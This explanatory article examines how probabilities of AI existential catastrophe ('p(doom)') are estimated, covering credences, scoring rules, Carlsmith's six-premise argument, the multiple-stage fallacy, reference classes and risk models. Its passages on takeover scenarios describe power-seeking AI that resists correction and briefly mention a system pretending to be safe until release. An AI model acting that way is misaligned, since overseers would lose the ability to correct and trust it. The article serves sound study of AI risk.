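# How probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are estimated, justified and reviewed

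## What does a probability of AI catastrophe state?

A probability of existential catastrophe from AI is someone's estimate, usually given as a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence is to lead to human extinction or to a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers, company executives, forecasters and philosophers have published estimates ranging from near 0% to near 100%. Some come from long written arguments, surveys or forecasting tournaments, but many are just answers to journalists' questions.

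People informally call this probability p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. The forum's readers and AI researchers used it as shorthand. Newspapers began using it in 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn of the risks in public.

These figures reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that his own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that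 human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Axios printed all three posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

The next day the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed with the figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%. He also said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

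### Credence and frequency

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. If an urn holds 100 balls, ten of them red, someone whose credence in extinction is 10% is as confident that it will happen as they are that a ball drawn at random will be red. An airline's accident rate, by contrast, is a frequency, the number of crashes divided by the number of flights. Nobody can calculate such a frequency for human extinction, which has not happened and can happen only once.

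Credences should follow the rules of probability even when there are no data. A person who gives extinction 10% must give survival 90%, and must give at least 10% to any broader outcome that includes extinction. But these rules don't determine what probability to give extinction in the first place. One person can give it 1% and another 90% without contradicting themselves.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure on this ground. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two men disagree about whether such a guess is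 worth stating. Hinton told the Guardian, in an interview that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening. He said people would stay out of a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a person may be unable to choose between 5%, 10% and 30% and still feel sure that 1% is too low. Philosophers call such a state an imprecise credence and represent it by a range of probabilities. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observed that inside an AI laboratory a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. So a reader who takes Hinton's 10% as a point estimate reads more precision into it than he intended. Hubinger's ">10%" is a lower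 bound, which both 11% and 90% satisfy. It is also his own view, and Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that Anthropic has not officially assigned a probability to extinction.

### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters can grade credences once they know the outcomes. One test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with frequencies. Of all the things a well-calibrated person gives 10%, about one in ten happens. Calibration alone is a weak test, since someone who states the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated without helping anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A scoring rule grades each forecast separately. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its usual form for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1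 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A person whose true credence is p and who states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper. If the penalty were just the size of the error, someone with a credence of 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 from stating 10% and only 0.10 from stating 0%.

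No one can grade a forecast without knowing what would count as the event happening. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related complaint about the September claims in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that people need to be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. It is hard to determine whether anyone can test these claims. Stating them fully is much easier, but the speakers mostly did not do so. Two people can compare their numbers only if they mean the same outcome, rule for attributing it to AI, date and condition.

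### The outcome

Three outcomes come up again and again, and they are easy to confuse.

- Extinction means that no humans are left alive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, told Scripps News that he means it literally, down to "the last human drawing the last breath".
- Existential catastrophe covers extinction and also a permanent and comparably severe loss of control. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, count permanent disempowerment by AI systems here, and also a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.
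- Global catastrophe, in the forecasting studies, means the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is more than 830 million deaths.

The last two overlap, but neither contains the other. A war that kills a billion people, after which the survivors rebuild, is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If machines took permanent control and left everybody alive, that would be an existential catastrophe with no deaths. Grey and Segerie also use a threshold of about 10% of the population for what they call catastrophic risk, but they count everyone affected rather than only those killed, so mass unemployment could qualify.

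Press accounts tend to merge different outcomes. International Business Times described four estimates as "different numbers on the same claim": Hinton's 10%, Hubinger's figure, a range of 10–25% for civilizational catastrophe from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the near-certainty of Soares's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky. But Axios quotes Amodei describing the 25% end of his range as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could happen without everyone dying.

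How much the choice matters is clearest where one person has answered for several outcomes at once. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training language models on human feedback and once led alignment research at OpenAI, did so in 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a LessWrong post, lists his figures:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability, 2023 |
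|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

"Powerful" here means powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The outcomes overlap, so the probabilities in the rows should not be added together. Christiano's opinion has been fairly reported with two different figures. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) took its headline from his probability of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead, while others have listed his p(doom) as 50%.

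The word "could" creates a smaller ambiguity. Derbyshire asked Hinton about a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Strictly, this is the probability that AI will be able to kill all humans, which must be at least as high as the probability that it will do so. Everybody in the exchange seems to have meant the probability that it will do so, but if a survey used the same wording, some respondents would answer one question and some the other.

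### Whether AI caused it

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) separates two broad routes to catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Grey and Segerie add harms that arise as AI spreads through an economy or a political system, with no single system or person at fault. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to help design a virus that kills most of humanity. One forecaster would count this as an AI catastrophe because AI played a part. Another would count it only if the group would have failed without the model, and a third would exclude it because the AI system did what its users told it to do.

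In 2023, Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die. An AI takeover accounted for 11 points of this. The other 9 came from causes such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or in the upheaval soon afterwards. Someone with the same beliefs could report 11% or 20%, depending only on their rule for attributing deaths to AI. Hubinger gave no such rule. According to the news site MyJoyOnline, he did not explain how AI might wipe people out, though he said that he was worried about future systems that improve themselves and that the risk from present models was low.

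### The date

Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away when he wrote, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* mixes the two periods. Its summary gives a risk of more than 10% for "this decade", while the article itself gives it for "within the next decade".

Confusing one time horizon with another can change a probability a lot. If the risk is constant at 10% per decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 for one decade and 0.9^7.4, or about 0.46, for the 7.4 decades from late 2026 to the end of 2100. The probability of catastrophe by 2100 is then about 54%. Two people who both hold this view would appear to disagree if one was asked about the next ten years and answered 10%, while the other was asked about the century and answered 54%.

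The conversion works only if the risk is constant, but many people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated around the arrival of systems far more capable than humans. The right-hand column below is for someone who expects the same 10% risk over the coming decade and none after that.

| Period, from late 2026 | Constant 10% per decade | 10% in the first decade, then none |
|---|---|---|
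| 3 years | 3% | 3% |
| To the end of 2030 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| To the end of 2100 | 54% | 10% |
| 100 years | 65% | 10% |

Hinton and Huang disagree by far less than their headline figures suggest, because only Huang's figure has a date. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* compared Hinton's undated 10–20% for catastrophic harm with Huang's 0% for the destruction of the world by 2030. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, Hinton's figure for the period to 2030 would be about 4%.

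Hinton once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now says perhaps ten years or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In the Guardian interview he gave a probability of 10–20% over the coming decades, a month after calling 10% reasonable for a single decade. At a constant rate, 10% per decade comes to 27% over three decades, which is above the range he gave. He may expect most of the risk soon, but given what he says about guesses, his figures are more likely too rough for this sort of arithmetic.

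### The condition

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Yudkowsky and Soares state their condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who thinks governments will prevent anyone from doing so could accept the whole argument and still expect humanity to survive.

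In three public lectures in November 2026, Christiano was more explicit than most people about what he meant by an AI takeover. He was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation by then but spoke only for himself. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. He called the risk of this within three years "high" but declined to give a number. He said there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of past cases that would show whether the probability is 10% or 50%, so any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion".

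He then said that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly as they could and in the easiest way. He hopes the true probability is much lower, because he does not expect people to do that, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He gave no number for that overall risk.

The link between the two is a weighted average. Write F for the fastest and easiest path and T for takeover:

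P(T) = P(T given F) × P(F) + P(T given not F) × P(not F)

If the first term is Christiano's 50% and the chance of takeover on every other path is, for illustration, 20%, then someone who gives the fastest path a 30% chance of happening gets 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 29% overall. Someone who gives it 80% gets 44%. These two people agree about how dangerous the technology is on either path, and their 15-point difference comes entirely from their views on politics and business. An overall probability also has to include how people react to warnings, including Christiano's, whereas his 50% assumes that nobody slows down.

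People can easily drop the conditions on someone else's probability when they repeat it. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the recording of the lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". This condition is looser than Christiano's, because AI companies could add no significant precautions without taking anything close to the fastest and easiest path. By the end of the same sentence, Wiblin was speaking of driving the risk down "from 50%", with no condition attached.

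## How is an estimate built from an argument?

Christiano's coin flip is a single judgement about everything that happens once people take the fastest path. An alternative, which forecasters call decomposition, is to write out how a catastrophe would happen as a series of claims, give each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities. A much-discussed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Joseph Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

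Carlsmith's argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands the world would therefore have a reason to gain power and keep it. If people build such systems with the wrong goals and lose control of them, they face opponents that resist correction. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He chose 2070 as his date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

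### Carlsmith's six premises

Each credence in the middle column is conditional on all the premises above it, and the right-hand column multiplies them as it goes down.

| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
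| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
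| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that A and B are both true is P(A) × P(B given A). The same rule extends to any number of claims, so Carlsmith cannot consistently hold these six credences and also think the whole series has a 20% chance of happening.

Carlsmith explains each credence, usually with reasons both for and against the premise. He gives 80% to premise 2 because planning and an understanding of the world would help with many of the tasks that people want AI to do. The other 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do those tasks just as well. His 40% for premise 3 has the longest explanation. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But the premise concerns only the situations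 that a system will actually meet, and developers can restrict those, limit what the system can do, and train it hard against any power-seeking they observe. A system could pretend to be safe until its release, but Carlsmith points out that this would require a particular set of incentives and that people will be watching for it.

He assigns 65% to premise 4, even though he expects smaller accidents to give some warning and companies have good reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. His reason is that if the first three premises are true, dangerous systems are tempting to use, and some developers will be less careful than others. He assigns 40% to premise 5 because $1 trillion in damage, which he compares to the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is much less severe than the disempowerment of everybody.

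Carlsmith's report gives the least support for its estimates of the first and last premises. The 65% for premise 1 rests on forecasts of AI progress that the report does not discuss, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own number. He admits that he has not thought very much about premise 6. Even for the middle premises, he gives reasons to avoid a credence close to 0% or 100%, but no reason to choose 40% for premise 3 rather than 30% or 55%, and no rule exists for turning such reasons into a percentage. Readers can still see which premise they disagree with, which they could not do if given only a p(doom).

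Carlsmith warns that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market and that readers should hold the numbers "very lightly". He worries that the story as a whole is a very specific way for the future to go, and that such stories are usually wrong. He also says that the people he talks to about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, their product ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

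Small changes in the credences can produce swings like these. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with any confidence whether their credence in premise 5 is 40% or 50%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had gone up to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the premises and no reasons for the change. If premise 1 were certain and his other original credences stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%, so he cannot have got above 10% only by becoming more confident that the technology will arrive in time. Only premises 3 and 5 had credences low enough that raising one of them could double the total. He may also have changed several credences at once.

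The philosopher Toby Ord had published a shorter calculation in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. He took the overall view of AI experts to be that there is about a one in two chance that systems will outperform humans at almost every task this century. In a podcast interview, he explained that he then gave humanity about an 80% chance of coming through that transition in charge of its future, and half of the remaining 20% is 10%. Carlsmith's original estimate splits into 65% for the technology becoming possible and 7.9% for catastrophe if it does. Ord was less confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, even though he allowed more time for it, but his total was higher because he thought the transition itself was more dangerous. Part of the gap comes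 from his longer period. Ord used one number for everything that Carlsmith split into five premises, so readers cannot tell from the numbers which of those premises the two disagree about.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should not make estimates in this way at all. He calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, and the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance that Trump would win the nomination, while prediction markets implied 75%.

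This doesn't prove that the original 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen and many people were surprised. The wiki entry makes the same point. The mistake is more likely to be in the estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so his chance of passing the fifth should have been higher than 50%.

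*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post by Jeff Kaufman (2016), quotes Yudkowsky on why multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can give too low an estimate. People may forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or may underestimate how much they would have changed their minds once those stages had happened. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky adds that people prefer probabilities near the middle, so listing enough stages can bring the overall probability close to zero.

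The last of these is easy to calculate. Here every step has the same conditional probability:

| Each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Multiplying six steps at 90% each gives 53%, so a conclusion can depend on six things and still be more likely than not. But if someone should be 90% confident of each step and writes 80% because 90% sounds arrogant, their total falls from 53% to 26%, even though no single answer looks unreasonable.

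The same habit can also raise a total. If the right probability for a step is 5% and a cautious person writes 20%, the product is four times too high. Whether this habit made Carlsmith's total of 5% too low therefore depends on whether the steps really are likely, which is what people disagree about. Nate Soares, who thinks they are, got 77% from a three-premise version of the same argument, so the format doesn't always produce a low answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he added that even 77% seemed a bit low to him, probably because he had not fully allowed for the fallacy in his quick estimates.

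Carlsmith knew about the problem and wrote that three-premise version himself as a check. His credences for the three premises were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. As he says, this is not much of a test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. His better reply is that the alternatives have problems too. Someone who gives one number for the whole outcome can easily overlook how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do require many.

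Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine that A, B and C have already happened and to judge D as one would then, and he took this as a reason to trust such estimates less. He still defended the method, saying that businesses use it all the time to predict how many people will get through each step towards becoming customers, and that these predictions are much better than guesses at the overall rate.

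A business, however, can count how many people got through each step last month, so its probabilities are frequencies and multiplying them combines them correctly. Carlsmith has no such counts for any of his premises. Kaufman's example is good evidence that decomposition helps when the inputs are good, but weaker evidence that people can supply good conditional credences about events unlike any they have seen. Kaufman said it would take many more examples than Silver's forecast and his own post to know whether the method usually helps.

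### Ways to fail and ways to succeed

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, meaning all six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts it with a disjunctive model that Soares proposed in July 2022, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

The case for the disjunctive version is that a good outcome may also need many things to go right. Perhaps researchers have to find a way to make very capable systems safe, every developer has to use it, everyone has to refrain from using the systems for terrible ends, and all this has to stay true for as long as such systems exist. If each of these four requirements has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 0.8^4, or 41%, and the risk is 59%. If the list grew to ten requirements at 80% each, the chance of success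 would be only 11%. A preference for middling probabilities therefore makes the risk look low in a long conjunctive argument and high in a long disjunctive one.

Both calculations are valid, and a consistent person would get the same answer from each if the two lists divided up the same possibilities, but in practice they cover different things. If one of Carlsmith's premises is false, the world escapes one kind of catastrophe but may still not get a good outcome. Suppose premise 3 is false because safe systems are almost as easy to build as dangerous ones. A careless company could still build a dangerous one, or a government could use perfectly obedient systems to set up a permanent dictatorship. Both would be failures under the four requirements above. Carlsmith leaves out the dictatorship because his subject is systems that nobody controls.

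So part of the difference between the two kinds of model comes from the choice of outcome. A list of requirements for success can't include every condition for a good future, because then pandemics, nuclear war and merely disappointing futures would also count as failures, and the result would no longer be a probability of catastrophe from AI.

Part of the objection still applies when everyone has the same outcome in mind. A reader who considers whether "some" systems will seek power may picture one project and estimate how likely it is to go wrong, but the premise is true if any project goes wrong. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Developers are not independent, since they use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents. If they all succeeded or failed together, the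 probability would be 5%. The right number is somewhere between the two, and a reader who pictures only one project starts at the bottom of that range. Carlsmith allowed for this when he explained his 65% for premise 4, mentioning the large number of actors and how much they differ in caution.

He also rewrote his argument as a list of ways things might turn out fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This checks whether gloomy phrasing had affected his answers, but it keeps the argument's structure, because any single item on the list is still enough for safety. So it doesn't settle his disagreement with Soares, which is about whether safety requires only one thing to go right or everything.

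### Catastrophes outside the premises

Carlsmith agrees that the product of his premises' probabilities is a lower bound on his own probability, because AI could disempower humanity without all six premises being true. Somebody might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally release one that did not look attractive to use. A system that does not quite meet his definitions might still seek power. When Carlsmith asked Soares for examples of such scenarios, Soares mostly pointed to accidental release, along with a general category of strange and surprising exceptions.

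Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for these cases, and calls the adjustment especially unprincipled. Its size matters more than he suggests. Write C for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI and S for his full set of premises. Then

P(C) = P(S) + P(C given not S) × P(not S)

because the sixth premise makes a catastrophe certain whenever S is true. P(S) is 5.1%, so P(not S) is 94.9%. An addition of one or two points means that Carlsmith gives C a chance of roughly 1–2% if any premise fails. Someone who accepted all six of his credences but gave C a 10% chance in those other worlds would have a total of 14.6%, and nearly two thirds of it would come from scenarios that the argument never describes.

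His defence is that the premises match what he is actually unsure about. If he learned that one of them was false, he would be much less worried, at least about the next half-century. This belief is reasonable, but it is a seventh credence, with far less argument behind it than premises 2 to 5. The total also leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon, catastrophes caused by faulty systems that do not seek power, and everything after 2070.

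The term "lower bound" can also mislead. The product is a minimum only for someone who accepts Carlsmith's six credences. If those are too high, the real risk may be well below 5%.

### Uncertain inputs

So far each premise has had a single probability. Carlsmith's swings between 1% and 10% suggest that a range would describe his uncertainty better, and some people have argued that using ranges makes the risk look much smaller.

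The idea comes from the Drake equation in astronomy, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors, such as the share of planets on which life appears. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replaced the single value for each factor with a range that reflected how little scientists know about it. They found that the average number of civilisations could be high even though there was also a high chance that ours is the only one.

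To do the same with Carlsmith's premises, one collects many people's credences for each premise, picks one at random for every premise, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. Most of the products are low, because a single credence of 5% keeps the product at or below 5%, since none of the others can exceed 100%. On this view, humanity probably lives in a world where the risk is small, and the familiar estimates of 10% or more come from a minority of very dangerous worlds.

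Even if most of the products are low, the risk may not be. Suppose there are two premises, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet.

| First premise | Second premise | Product | Chance of this row if independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
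| 90% | 90% | 81% | 25% | 50% |
| **Mean product** | | | **25%** | **41%** |

In the independent case, three of the four rows have a product below 10%, and the median is 9%. But a person who has to bet on the outcome today, or decide how much to spend on preventing it, should use the mean, which is 25%. Giving each premise 50% and multiplying produces the same result, because the mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, however wide the ranges are. Uncertainty of this kind doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, but it does change what is worth finding out. Here the last row accounts for 81% of the total risk, so research that could determine whether that row applies would be valuable.

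The right-hand column is more of a problem for the method. Picking each premise's answer from a different person assumes that the answers are unrelated, but there are good reasons to expect them to move together. If it is very hard to understand what an AI system is doing, premises 3 and 5 both become more likely, the latter because people would find it harder to correct a system that had already gone wrong. With two premises, the mean rises from 25% if the answers are independent to 41% if they move together. With six premises that are each 10% or 90%, it rises from 1.6% to 27%, a 17-fold difference, even though each premise taken alone averages 50% in both cases. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges and noted that it failed to capture some kinds of correlation.

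In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a different model, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which doom requires several layers of protection to fail. He argues that someone who has no idea how reliable the layers are should assign doom a higher probability than might at first seem right, because of how the layers are related.

Multiplication gives the right answer when the probability of each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the two-premise example, both premises start at 50%. If they are correlated and the first is true, the world is probably one of the dangerous ones, so credence in the second should rise to 82%. Multiplying 50% by 82% gives the correct 41%. Someone who leaves the second premise at 50% gets 25% and makes the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

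## Can past cases or a risk model supply the number?

Carlsmith chose his credences by judgement, but forecasters usually prefer to start with data. They pick a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and take the frequency of the outcome in that set as a starting estimate, or prior. Then they adjust it for how the new case differs. A forecaster estimating a new restaurant's chance of surviving its first year, for example, would start with the share of past restaurants that survived theirs.

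No AI has yet outperformed humans at everything, so any reference class for such an AI is an analogy. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected the analogies that seemed most relevant and worked out what each would imply about the chance of human extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species much more intelligent than existing ones | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
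| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | Human extinctions (none) | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0–59% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

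The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest. The range within a single class can be just as wide. About half of very large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, which gives a prior of 50% if humans are the only relevant newcomers. Freitas-Groff also considered counting all eight species of great ape, because the other seven are intelligent too. As far as he knows, those seven have not driven anything to extinction, so including them lowers the prior to 6%. Counting all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%. He also had to decide how quickly AI would act. If it took as long as humans did, it would cause almost none of the extinctions within fifty years, but if its speed depended on how much computation it performed, it would cause all of them in that time. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

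Overall, he put the prior for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a geometric mean of 0.03% and an arithmetic mean of 4%. Very small values lower a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. If the classes are rival hypotheses about the true risk, the arithmetic mean is the one to bet with, for the same reason as in the two-premise example above.

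His priors for AI taking over resources that humans now control were higher, between 5% and 60%. One analogy was with governments and corporations, which combine many minds and, by his weighted average, control about 20% of resources. Such a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, because people might be glad to have AI run much of the economy.

Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which one a high or low estimate depends on. He gives most weight to the class of intelligent species. He thinks the figure for asteroids and similar threats is probably too low for AI, because killing every human is hard to do by accident and easier for something that pursues goals. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a claim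 about how AI would behave, which past cases don't settle. Carlsmith's premises already contain claims of this kind.

### Laplace's rule of succession

No past invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. Few people would conclude that the probability is zero too. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an alternative. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

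(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every frequency f between 0 and 1 was equally likely. For a given f, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − f)^n. Averaging f, weighted by these probabilities, gives 1/(n + 2).

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, applied the rule to natural causes of extinction. No natural cause has wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so the rule gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, for the next century. They treat this as a ceiling. With no trials at all, the rule would give 50%, and someone who knows how hard it is to kill everybody would start with a much lower probability.

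Counting in years instead of centuries hardly changes the result. After n trials without the event, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). For 10,000 past years and 100 future ones, this is again about 1%. The length of the record matters much more. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and 2,000 centuries without extinction lower the ceiling to 0.05%.

For AI, it is unclear what would count as a trial. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. He used a variant of Laplace's rule that starts with more weight on frequencies near 0 and 1, and gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) when the event has not happened in n trials. His results correspond to about 81 inventions, or nine when he grouped similar ones.

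| Trials without extinction | Freitas-Groff's rule | Laplace's rule | Frequency that would leave a 1% chance of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 categories of invention | 5.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| 81 single inventions | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Both rows use the same history, but grouping the inventions raises the estimate about eightfold. Nine trials can rule out little, as the last column shows. Even if 40% of such categories led to extinction, there would be a 1% chance of getting through nine of them without extinction. And if only AI systems that outperform humans count as trials, there have been none, so Laplace's rule gives 50% regardless of any facts about AI.

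Critch and Krueger's ceiling also applies only to natural causes, because nature, unlike technology, has changed little in 10,000 years. A long record of survival is weak evidence about a danger that was absent for nearly all of that time.

### Risk models from engineering

Engineers also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a reactor accident down into failures of individual parts and operator errors, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. This is decomposition again, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

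Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted the approach to AI. They work mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is split further into the stages of an attack.
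3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics, past cases and expert advice. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly harm.

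With invented numbers, one scenario might look like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $173 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the damage more than triples. In the real models, each answer is a range, and a computer samples repeatedly from these ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, as in the exercise with Carlsmith's premises. The output can be a statement such as "there is a 10% chance of more than $500 million in damage this year". In each run, the computer takes all its values from the same expert, which avoids the mistake of mixing different people's answers as if they were unrelated.

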